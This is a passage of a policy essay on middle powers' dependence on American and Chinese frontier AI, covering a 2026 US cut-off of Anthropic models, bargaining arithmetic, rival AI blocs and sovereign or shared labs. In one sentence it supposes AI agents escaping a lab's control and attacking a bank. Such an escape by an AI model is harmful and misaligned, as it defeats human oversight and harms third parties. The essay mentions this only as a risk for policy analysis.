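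The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with Washington. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to the public.

### What a temporary cut-off proves

Before June, European officials could worry about losing access to American models, but it was only a possibility. With the order, Washington cut off access in a day without consulting its allies, and no foreign government had any means of appeal.

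The cutoff is much weaker evidence that the United States would use AI to coerce its allies. Washington demanded nothing from Canada or Japan in return for restoring access, and Americans lost the models too. The government seems to have been worried about a security flaw and to have chosen a very blunt remedy.

The episode is also weak evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone had built anything important on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. A cut-off would do far more harm to a hospital that had used one model for two years and had tested and certified its software with it.

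The security case for the order looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could spot the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order did little to stop attackers and denied Canadians help from Fable that they could have got from a Chinese competitor.

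In place of the order, Anthropic agreed to give designated US agencies early access to its most powerful models, to warn them quickly about new ways around its safeguards, and to supply computing power for government tests. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two sides had worked on Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Other governments regained access but received no comparable promises. Anthropic has asked for a lasting, transparent process set out in regulation. This would make future restrictions more predictable, but it is unclear whether foreigners could use the process to challenge them.

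### Canada and Europe

Carney had already described weaponised interdependence, without using the term, at Davos in January 2026. He said great powers had begun using "economic integration as weapons" and urged middle powers to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". On 5 June, a week before the order, he warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

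Carney's reaction to the cut-off itself was milder. "Nobody has done anything wrong," he said, but it would be wrong to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, likened dependence on a few models to the risks that had built up in the banking system (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

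That is an instrumental objection. A banker with too many loans to one borrower has a problem even if the borrower is honest, and the usual answer is to lend to others. For AI the answer depends on which others. Suppose that each of two suppliers is unavailable 5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, a customer of both has neither for only

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

If one government can cut off both suppliers, the chance of losing both could be as high as 5%, and the second contract may add no protection. Something close to this happened in June, when Washington restricted the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Canada would have to diversify across countries, or keep models of its own, to get the benefit Carney has in mind.

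The EU made two complaints that are in tension. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, appealed for Europe to be treated as a friend, saying that it "represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as reported in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). In the same statement she said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", meaning that Europe should not have to rely on such treatment. The EU can reasonably want good access this year and independence later, but the more convincingly it promises independence, the less reason American companies and officials have to regard it as a loyal customer.

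France has pressed for independence longest. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe refused to be a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies. France has some of what independence requires, including open-weight models from its start-up Mistral and plentiful nuclear power for its data centres. But Mistral trains on Nvidia's chips, so France is in a stronger position on models than on hardware.

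### Japan, South Korea and the Gulf

Japan asked for an explanation and did not threaten to go its own way. It has good reason to stay close to Washington because it has more to fear from Beijing. China has restricted imports of dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical, from Japan (Japan Today, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). China has also limited sales to Japan of goods such as rare earths, and Donald Trump reportedly urged Xi Jinping to lift those limits when they met in September 2026 (Japan Today, *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*). Because Japan can ask the American president for that kind of help, it may well put up with 19 days without Fable.

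South Korea is building its own models while keeping its alliance with the United States. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to be one of the top three in AI, and Narendra Modi wants the same for India. The South Korean government has been funding a contest among Korean companies to produce a "sovereign" model. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's entry reused components of Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea also has a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The only other large producer is American.

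The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in choosing a side. Peng Xiao, who runs its leading AI company, G42, told the *Financial Times* in 2023, "We cannot work with both sides," and the company then cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. In return, the Emirates has won American approval for advanced chips and a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with nearly 30 times the power of Huawei's present site at Horinger. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with an AI superpower as one of four ways to gain more control over AI. But every shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi needs an American licence, so its control depends on continued American approval.

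### Four scenarios

How much a country should worry about losing access depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the two most important factors for middle powers are how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the advantage of the best models over cheap or open ones. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium |
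|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small |

They describe Chokepoint World as a scenario in which huge amounts of compute bring huge gains, labs prevent rivals from copying their models through distillation, and the United States stays ahead in chips. Washington would then have the means and the motive to ration access to its best systems. They see the June restrictions as the start of such rationing and recommend that governments look for chokepoints of their own, which would be useful in nearly every scenario and most useful in this one.

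The Netherlands already has leverage through ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require. If Washington cut Dutch hospitals and ministries off from frontier models, the Dutch government could stop licensing exports of these machines. Chipmakers in Taiwan could not expand without them, and neither could Nvidia, which relies on those chipmakers.

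The threat has two weaknesses. First, the United States can also stop the machines, because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego. Second, the threat would take effect much more slowly than a cut-off of AI access. Anthropic disabled Fable in hours, whereas chip factories would keep running on the machines they had, perhaps for years if they could get parts and repairs. Withholding maintenance would hurt sooner, but not within a day. If AI progress is very fast, even months may be too long to wait. This counts against the advice that a chokepoint is most valuable in Chokepoint World, though even a slow threat might deter Washington from imposing a long ban.

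Canada has no comparable position in the AI supply chain. But Americans need other things from Canada, including oil, potash and electricity, and Winter-Levy and his co-authors accept that dependence outside AI can also protect a country. Ontario tried to use that dependence in March 2025, when it put a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to three American states in response to Trump's tariffs. Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after it began. Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, so it usually has more to lose from a trade dispute. In Chokepoint World, Canada would depend mostly on American goodwill.

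If progress were slow and the premium large, the Netherlands and Canada would probably both be in a favoured tier because they are long-standing US allies. The Dutch would have time to use ASML to negotiate for guarantees, while Canada would have to accept the tier it was given.

The difference between the two countries nearly disappears when the premium is small, because either could fall back on open-weight models. Both would still need chips, so ASML would have some value even then. If progress were fast, their main problem would be reorganising schools, hospitals and firms quickly enough, and owning a chokepoint would not speed up a health service that takes six years to approve new software. Slow progress would give them longer to reorganise.

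Today's world is closest to one with fast progress and a small premium, but in June the US government acted as if the premium were large. Governments restrict models based on what they fear, often before anyone has properly measured the gap. A middle power could therefore face the restrictions of Chokepoint World even while the premium is small, which would be irritating but survivable.

### The case for staying close to Washington

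Some analysts think that middle powers put too much weight on independence. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race these countries can win is the one to adopt frontier AI in their economies and governments. The research group Forethought advises democratic middle powers to help the United States beat China and to insist on continued access to frontier AI and new technologies in return. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* adds a safety argument for access. It says that protection from AI-powered attacks depends on having the best foreign defensive systems, because a weaker sovereign model might not stop the most capable attackers.

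Simple arithmetic supports them, up to a point. Suppose a year's use of the best American model is worth 100 to a country, and the best model it can run without permission is worth 80. Suppose also that the country loses access to the American model for 19 days every year.

| Policy | Value over a year |
|---|---|
| American model only | 100 × 346/365 ≈ 95 |
| Independent model only | 80 |
| American model, with the other in reserve | 95 + 80 × 19/365 ≈ 99 |

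On these numbers, relying on Washington is worse than doing without it only if cut-offs last more than 73 days a year. Keeping a reserve is better than either if it costs less than the four extra points it brings. Open-weight models are free to download, so the cost is mainly servers, staff and regular practice in switching.

The calculation treats all days alike, which makes dependence look better than it is. A government is most likely to need the best defensive model during a cyberattack or a war, which is also when Washington might want to restrict access to it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a power that expects AI to decide wars has reason to guard its models closely, even from third countries.

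A loyal ally can't count on being rewarded, either. Forethought concedes that securing a reward is hard, and asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States refused it access. In September 2025, Britain signed a technology partnership with the United States that covered AI, among other things. Three months later, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended it over disputes about food standards and Britain's tax on digital companies.

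The United States has a commercial reason to be a reliable supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the American lead gives Washington only a narrow and probably shrinking window to influence how AI spreads. Customers who fear a cut-off can turn to Chinese open-weight models, which restrains Washington while frontier models are only slightly better. If that advantage grew, customers would have no comparable alternative, and the restraint would weaken when they needed it most. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* presents Leicht, an advocate of adoption, as also favouring a jointly built frontier model, so even he doesn't think access is enough.

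### Would they cut others off?

In June the Commission demanded that controls not discriminate against partners. A rule that barred Pakistan and Malawi but exempted Europe would have met that demand. None of the 14 countries on the *Financial Times*'s list of new Glasswing members is in Africa or Latin America. A Kenyan bank needs protection from hackers as much as a Belgian one does, but the governments inside the programme had little to gain by complaining on its behalf, and they objected most strongly to needing permission after they had lost it themselves.

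Some middle powers already control chokepoints, so we can apply the insider test to how they have used them. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government has withheld the licence since 2019. The government acted under heavy American pressure and had security reasons of its own, but a Chinese engineer would see little difference between the withheld licence and the order to Anthropic.

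Japan is a clearer case because it acted against another American ally. In July 2019 it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chip and display makers bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. Japanese officials cited security, but the measure followed South Korean court rulings ordering Japanese firms to compensate people they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after relations improved. By then, South Korea had spent heavily on finding other suppliers and making more of the chemicals itself, much as Carney now recommends for AI.

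## Rival blocs, joint control or a single winner

South Korea could stop relying on Japanese chemicals because companies elsewhere were able to make them. Whether a country can do the same with advanced AI depends largely on how the United States and China treat each other. They may compete for other countries' business, or they may agree to manage AI between them, leaving everyone else to accept the result. Or one may get so far ahead that the other is no longer a real alternative. People use "duopoly" loosely for all three, though the last would be a monopoly.

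### A simple bargain

Suppose a country values AI services at 100 and already buys them from one of the two powers. Switching to the other would cost it 30, because its ministries would have to move their records, rewrite software and retrain staff. For simplicity, assume providing the services costs the supplier nothing.

If the two powers are rivals, the other one will cut its price to zero if it must. By switching, the country would end up with 100 − 30 = 70, so its present supplier can charge up to 30 before it leaves. If the two act together, or only one remains, leaving means having no AI at all, and the supplier can charge up to 100. In general:

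most a supplier can extract = 100 − value of the country's best alternative

The US or China could ask for mining rights, a vote at the UN or a promise to keep out the other's equipment, instead of charging money for AI.

| Situation | What the country has if it leaves | Most the supplier can extract |
|---|---|---|
| Two rival suppliers | 100 − 30 = 70 | 30 |
| Two rivals, but leaving also forfeits military help worth 40 | 100 − 30 − 40 = 30 | 70 |
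| Two suppliers acting together, or only one | 0 | 100 |
| The same, but the country can run an open-weight model worth 80 | 80 − 30 = 50 | 50 |

A pact between two suppliers is less secure than a monopoly, because each can gain by secretly undercutting the other. Members of the oil cartel OPEC have often pumped more than their quotas for this reason.

The example leaves out a lot. A country with something the supplier badly needs can push the price below these limits. Suppliers may also offer very low prices to win new customers, then raise them once switching is expensive. And a supplier may care more about keeping its rival out than about payment, and so demand exclusivity even at a loss.

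The example also leaves out armed force. In 1955 Egypt bought weapons from the Soviet bloc while asking the United States to help pay for a dam at Aswan. Washington withdrew its offer the next year. Egypt then nationalised the Suez Canal to raise money, and Britain, France and Israel invaded. The Soviet Union later helped to finance and build the dam, as the example predicts when suppliers compete.

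### Which objections apply

The instrumental objection is strongest under rivalry, since two powers afraid of losing may skip safety tests or go to war. The distributive objection is weaker because customers can bargain for a better share. The domination objection still applies, but the cost of switching, which is 30 in the example, limits each power's hold over a customer.

Joint control would reduce the danger of a race but strengthen the other two objections. On Pettit's account, the US and China don't currently dominate anyone as a pair, because they have no understanding that they will back each other up. A working agreement between them could create that understanding.

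The domination objection would apply in full to a single winner, because nobody could block the winner's decisions. Under joint control, each partner could at least block the other. A win would end the race, but the period just before it could be the most dangerous.

### Kazakhstan joins both sides

The United States and China now lead rival AI groups with formal memberships. Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains that India joined in February 2026, had 25 signatories by October. China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, 29 governments signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July, and Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups. Together the groups include 53 countries, which leaves about 140 UN members in neither.

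Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before it signed up to WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then sat beside Xi Jinping at a conference in Shanghai and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

Kazakhstan gets its most important equipment from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and it had to postpone the first while it waited for an American export licence. RUSI also describes plans for a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with 100,000 GPUs and a planned investment of $10 billion. The government hopes to open the first 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, roughly the power Huawei's Horinger site has now. China invests heavily in the wider economy, and local officials put its direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to the Associated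 Press report *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026).

In an interview with Chan and Tang, Kyle Chan of Brookings called countries in this position "swing countries". He thinks they have some power because Beijing needs partners to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. Indonesia has joined WAICO, but Mari Pangestu, a senior economic adviser to its government, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system". Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, says it is considering WAICO. A Japanese academic told Chan and Tang that even Japan, which is closely aligned with Washington, is unlikely to reject cheap Chinese models for low-risk work.

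The US and China both want resources from these countries. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and Indonesia has nickel and copper. A small country with no minerals or spare electricity has much less to bargain with, however fiercely the US and China compete.

Washington has started to object to dual membership. In September RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported signals that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both groups. The State Department later told Chan and Tang that trusted partners could not seriously take part in "initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Kazakhstan was still in both groups in late October, so Washington had not yet gone beyond a warning.

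If Washington did enforce it, Kazakhstan would roughly fit the second row of the table, where a country that leaves a supplier loses more than the money it spends on switching. It would probably need American chips more than a seat in a new organisation. But it also has long borders with China and Russia, both founders of WAICO, and would find it hard to ignore their displeasure.

### What the two powers offer

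In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. The program asks groups of companies to put together "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the government can support the packages it chooses with loans and other finance. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

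A package is convenient for a country with few engineers of its own, but it makes switching suppliers harder. A hospital that buys only a model can replace it fairly easily, but one that also gets its servers, records system and security from the same group of companies has to replace everything at once. In the example, the cost of switching might rise from 30 to 60, and the supplier could then extract up to 60 even with a rival in the market.

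China offers cheap models and public money. The research group AidData, cited by Chan and Tang, found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. This funding is consistent with a supplier spending early to win customers, but also with ordinary development aid.

China presents WAICO as open to all. Its embassy in Washington told Chan and Tang that "AI should not be owned by major countries", though China is one of the two countries that own most of it. *Charting global governance for Ai* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, presents the Shanghai conference as part of a contest over who will write AI's rules. WAICO gives its members a formal place in that contest, but they have no more say over the next version of Qwen than they had before,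 unless WAICO's rules somehow come to bind Chinese companies.

In October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but exempts use through websites and apps, and technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

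The draft changes nothing today for a university in Kampala that has already downloaded Qwen. It matters more to a government that wants a Chinese company to install a private model in the government's data centre, because Beijing could refuse permission. Future open-weight releases would also need a licence, though through a simplified procedure. China has so far been the obvious alternative when Washington restricts access, but it would be less dependable if Beijing had similar powers.

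### India and the Gulf as suppliers

Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that India and the Gulf states, as well as China, are giving countries of the Global South new choices. A third supplier would help most if it could keep supplying a country when the other two cut it off.

Few can do that yet. In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia for chips. Sherkala, one of Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models, came from a company in the United Arab Emirates, which built it on weights published by the American company Meta. A Kazakh ministry that chooses Sherkala therefore has both a Gulf and an American supplier.

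These suppliers are still useful because they adapt models to languages that American companies neglect. But they wouldn't protect a country if Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict new chips and models, because the suppliers would face the same restrictions. The more of their own hardware they make, the less those restrictions would affect them.

### Is the room for choice shrinking?

Experts who spoke to Chan and Tang think countries may be losing their freedom to choose between the two powers. The demands for loyalty and the export controls support this view. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in data centres in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*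 (2026), a Reuters report. A data centre in Malaysia that hoped to serve Chinese customers could lose business because of a rule that Malaysia had no part in making.

For models, the evidence points the other way. García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models, fell from about 70% to 30% in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5, about 36 times as much. OpenRouter's users are unusually ready to switch because the service is designed to make switching easy, but many of them still found a Chinese model good enough.

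Governments will also find it hard to police such choices. Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026), a Pakistani opinion article, points out that models are much harder to control across a whole country than a government's coalition membership might suggest. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, for example, its start-ups would keep downloading DeepSeek.

Countries' choices are narrowing for chips and alliances but not, so far, for models. Many have two rival suppliers for software but close to a single supplier for hardware. A swing country can therefore get a good deal on software, the part of AI it could most easily replace anyway.

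### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

The two powers also held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and resumed them in 2026. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times claimed that the Trump administration wanted the new talks because Beijing had just gained 28 partner countries in Shanghai. The commentators had an interest in saying so, but if they were right, swing countries influenced the talks without taking part in them.

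After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House and China both announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the official Chinese report, adds no detail. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

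Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side has to tell the other. Neither announcement provides for warning anyone else. If an American lab's AI agents escaped its control and attacked a bank in São Paulo, Washington might tell Beijing before it told Brazil.

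Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in any military decision AI makes. In the same remarks he gave a narrower rule, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The narrower rule would probably let a drone decide by itself to fire on a single truck, which the first would forbid.

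Nobody can check which rule the presidents meant, because no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Biden and Xi's agreement in Lima in November 2024 was much narrower, saying that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

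None of this amounts to joint control of AI, since the two powers have so far agreed only to telephone each other. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026) observed in *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* that the September summit did not ease American export controls. The Commerce Department tightened them days before Shenzhen. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had noticed a similar gap in September between what Trump's officials were discussing and what he said in public.

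### How outsiders reacted

García Herrero wrote that the rest of the world, including Europe, "is not part of the conversation". She expects the United States and China to manage their own incidents, each with a club of followers, while Brussels regulates products it doesn't make. In India, the former diplomat K. C. Singh wrote a column on the summit with "India Frozen Out" in its headline. In *US-China Thaw*, Singh (2026) recalled that Trump had called his earlier meeting with Xi in Beijing a "G-2", implying that the United States and China were the two premier powers.

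In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman called the Shenzhen meeting, which Vladimir Putin also attended, "Yalta 2.0". At the 1945 Yalta conference, the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Poland's future with no Polish government in the room. But Rachman wrote that nothing significant had been agreed at Shenzhen. Russia is far behind in AI, so its presence suggests that he was troubled by great powers meeting without the countries affected, whatever the subject.

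Europe's complaint was partly that the two powers had agreed on too little. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had endorsed slowing the development of frontier AI, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN for controls on frontier models. García Herrero says the summit ignored them. Europeans can consistently want both restraint from the two powers and a say in how it is done. But if they could have only one, many would presumably prefer a good agreement made without them to a dangerous race in which they also had no say.

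### Agreements that protect everyone

The best argument for talks between the United States and China is that the dangers they would address also threaten other countries. A war between the two would hurt almost every country, if only because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. An escaped AI agent wouldn't stay within the countries at the talks. Including every country could also stall practical measures, and an emergency telephone line might never open if 163 delegations had to approve it. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, similarly argue that the two countries have plenty to discuss even if they are unwilling to slow down.

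Nuclear history supports this argument up to a point. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Radioactive fallout declined, which benefited people even in countries that had no part in the negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow largely drafted, followed in 1968. It probably also made the world safer, but most of its burden fell on countries without nuclear weapons.

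The test ban restrained the countries that wrote it, while the later treaty mainly restrained others. Judged by whom it restrains, what the United States and China have agreed on AI gives outsiders little reason to object, since the incident channel and the promise about military decisions place no obligations on other countries. Outsiders would have good reason to object to a pact that stopped Chinese companies from publishing open-weight models or limited chip sales to India, even if both powers believed it was safer. In the example, such a pact could remove the open-weight model from the last row of the table and increase the most a supplier can extract, from 50 to 100.

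A joint slowdown could work like a cartel or help other countries, depending on which labs it bound. If it bound only American and Chinese labs, it would give France and India time to catch up, but if it bound everyone, it would preserve the current ranking. García Herrero reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slowing frontier AI development while keeping democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

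### One power ahead for good

Trump's own view, quoted by Chan and Tang, is that "whoever wins AI, wins". The idea is that a small lead could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the follower always stays six months behind, but progress gets faster. If capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4.

If it doubles every month, the same six months are worth

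2^(6/1) = 64.

A customer might not notice the first gap, but the second would make the follower's product useless for anything important. Capability isn't a single quantity that can be measured this neatly, and a follower that can copy the leader's outputs may shorten the delay as progress accelerates. Still, the calculation shows how China could stay only months behind and no longer be an alternative to the US.

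The United States is more likely to win because it has much more compute. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry. But Chinese models have kept up well enough that neither country looks close to a permanent victory.

Other countries could suffer before anyone won the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state about to lose would have reason to sabotage its rival's AI projects, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Some of those data centres are in third countries. A 5-gigawatt American-licensed campus in Abu Dhabi would be an obvious target, as would a smaller one in Ekibastuz, Kazakhstan.

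An ally of the winner might do well afterwards. Canadians would surely rather live under an American monopoly than a Chinese one, and Washington might treat them generously. But Canada, like other customers of American companies, now gets some of its bargaining power from being able to buy elsewhere. These customers all benefit if a second supplier survives, even those who never buy from it, but each has a reason to let others pay to support it.

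## Ways to spread control, and the case that spreading it is dangerous

The most direct way for a country to get another supplier of AI is to build one, alone or with others. Governments can also use models that anyone can download, pay for poorer countries' access, or press the United States and China to accept limits. Each remedy addresses a different complaint about the duopoly, but many people who fear an AI catastrophe think some of these remedies would make the world more dangerous.

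### National sovereign AI

Most sovereign AI programmes spend public money on chips, let local companies train models on them and encourage ministries to use those models. South Korea has one of the largest. Digital Watch's *South Korea to sharply increase spending to power AI-based growth* reports that the government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (Yoo, 2026) reports a proposed further increase of 67% for 2027. The 2027 budget bill includes 12 trillion won ($8–9 billion) for public AI and Korean models, according to Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026).

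A frontier-scale training site costs several times that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's site has cost $35.8 billion so far and will have cost $58.0 billion by early 2027.

| Announced AI budget | Period | US dollars | Share of Colossus 2's cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, public AI and own models | 2027 | 8–9 billion | 22–25% |
| European Union, AI gigafactories | Several years | about 23 billion | 64% |
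| Brazil, national AI plan | 2024–2028 | 4 billion | 11% |
| Canada, sovereign compute strategy | Five years from 2024 | 1.4 billion | 4% |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | Five years from 2024 | 1.2 billion | 3% |
| All five | | about 38 billion | about 106% |

The five budgets together would pay for one Colossus 2 as it stands today, or about two thirds of the site planned for early 2027. Even this comparison makes the middle powers look better funded than they are, because most of the budgets cover several years, the EU hopes private investors will supply part of its total, and Brazil will spend most of its money on business innovation. By contrast, five American companies planned capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

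The gap looks smaller when measured by yearly cost. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a large AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, with the price of the chips spread over their working lives. For the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, that comes to

946 × $8.5 million ≈ $8.0 billion a year.

South Korea could just about afford this if it spent nothing on researchers, models or public services. But the site would soon fall behind. The computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. A copy of today's Colossus 2 that opened then would have 30% of Hyperion's capacity.

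National programmes will therefore mostly produce models that lag behind the best. Such models could still keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off. That addresses much of the domination objection for the country that pays for them, at least until it needs new American chips. It also addresses Mark Carney's instrumental objection to relying on too few models. It does not narrow the gap in access between South Korea and Laos. Chatham House recommends sovereign AI strategies but accepts that complete independence is out of reach.

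### A shared laboratory

Several countries might reach the frontier together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a joint laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power until they open | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
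| Access to foreign coding agents | 3 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The laboratory would need about 3 million chips, nearly seven times as many as Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, so the five or six gigawatts in Leicht's plan would cost $190–230 billion at American prices. He adds a premium because the builders would be inexperienced and would have to compete for chips. Some of his smaller figures are inconsistent. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but they would cost less than $5 billion at the $5–8 million a year he proposes to pay each of them.

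Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and remain open to admitting Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights. Canadians would share control of a frontier model, which largely answers the domination objection for them. A Kenyan hospital would gain another foreign supplier and could bargain for better terms, but Kenya would have no more say than before.

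The laboratory would also depend on the United States, the country it was meant to escape, because it would need Nvidia's chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht suggests that members threaten to withhold chokepoint goods such as Dutch lithography machines if Washington blocks the chips. But Washington could offer individual members better terms to leave. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a draft US letter warning 35 countries that they would lose their place in an American-led coalition if they also joined China's.

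Leicht doesn't expect governments to find the money. He thinks the price rises by about $100 billion with every six months of delay, according to Reed, who wrote up an interview with him.

Supporters of a joint laboratory often compare it to Airbus, which European governments set up in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers. Public AI (2025) calls its proposal "Airbus for AI" and would treat the models as a public good. Airbus did overtake Boeing in annual airliner deliveries, but only in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes an optimistic case about talent, on the grounds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have left those countries, such as a French researcher at a company in San Francisco,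 and the laboratory would still have to persuade them to return.

A cheaper laboratory could aim to stay slightly behind the frontier. Leicht thinks this would not serve its purpose. If Washington restricts access to the best models, the follower can't learn from them and falls far behind, and if it doesn't, countries can buy American models for less. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. The earlier bargaining example supports this, because a fallback worth 80 halved what two suppliers acting together could extract, and would do so even if the country never used it.

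Governments can also share chips without sharing a laboratory. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five together would have slightly more chips than Colossus 2 has now, but the chips would be split across five sites, which suits many medium-sized projects better than one enormous training run. This would improve access within Europe, but it would spread control only if a small member such as Latvia had a right to computing time instead of having to ask for it.

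### Open-weight models

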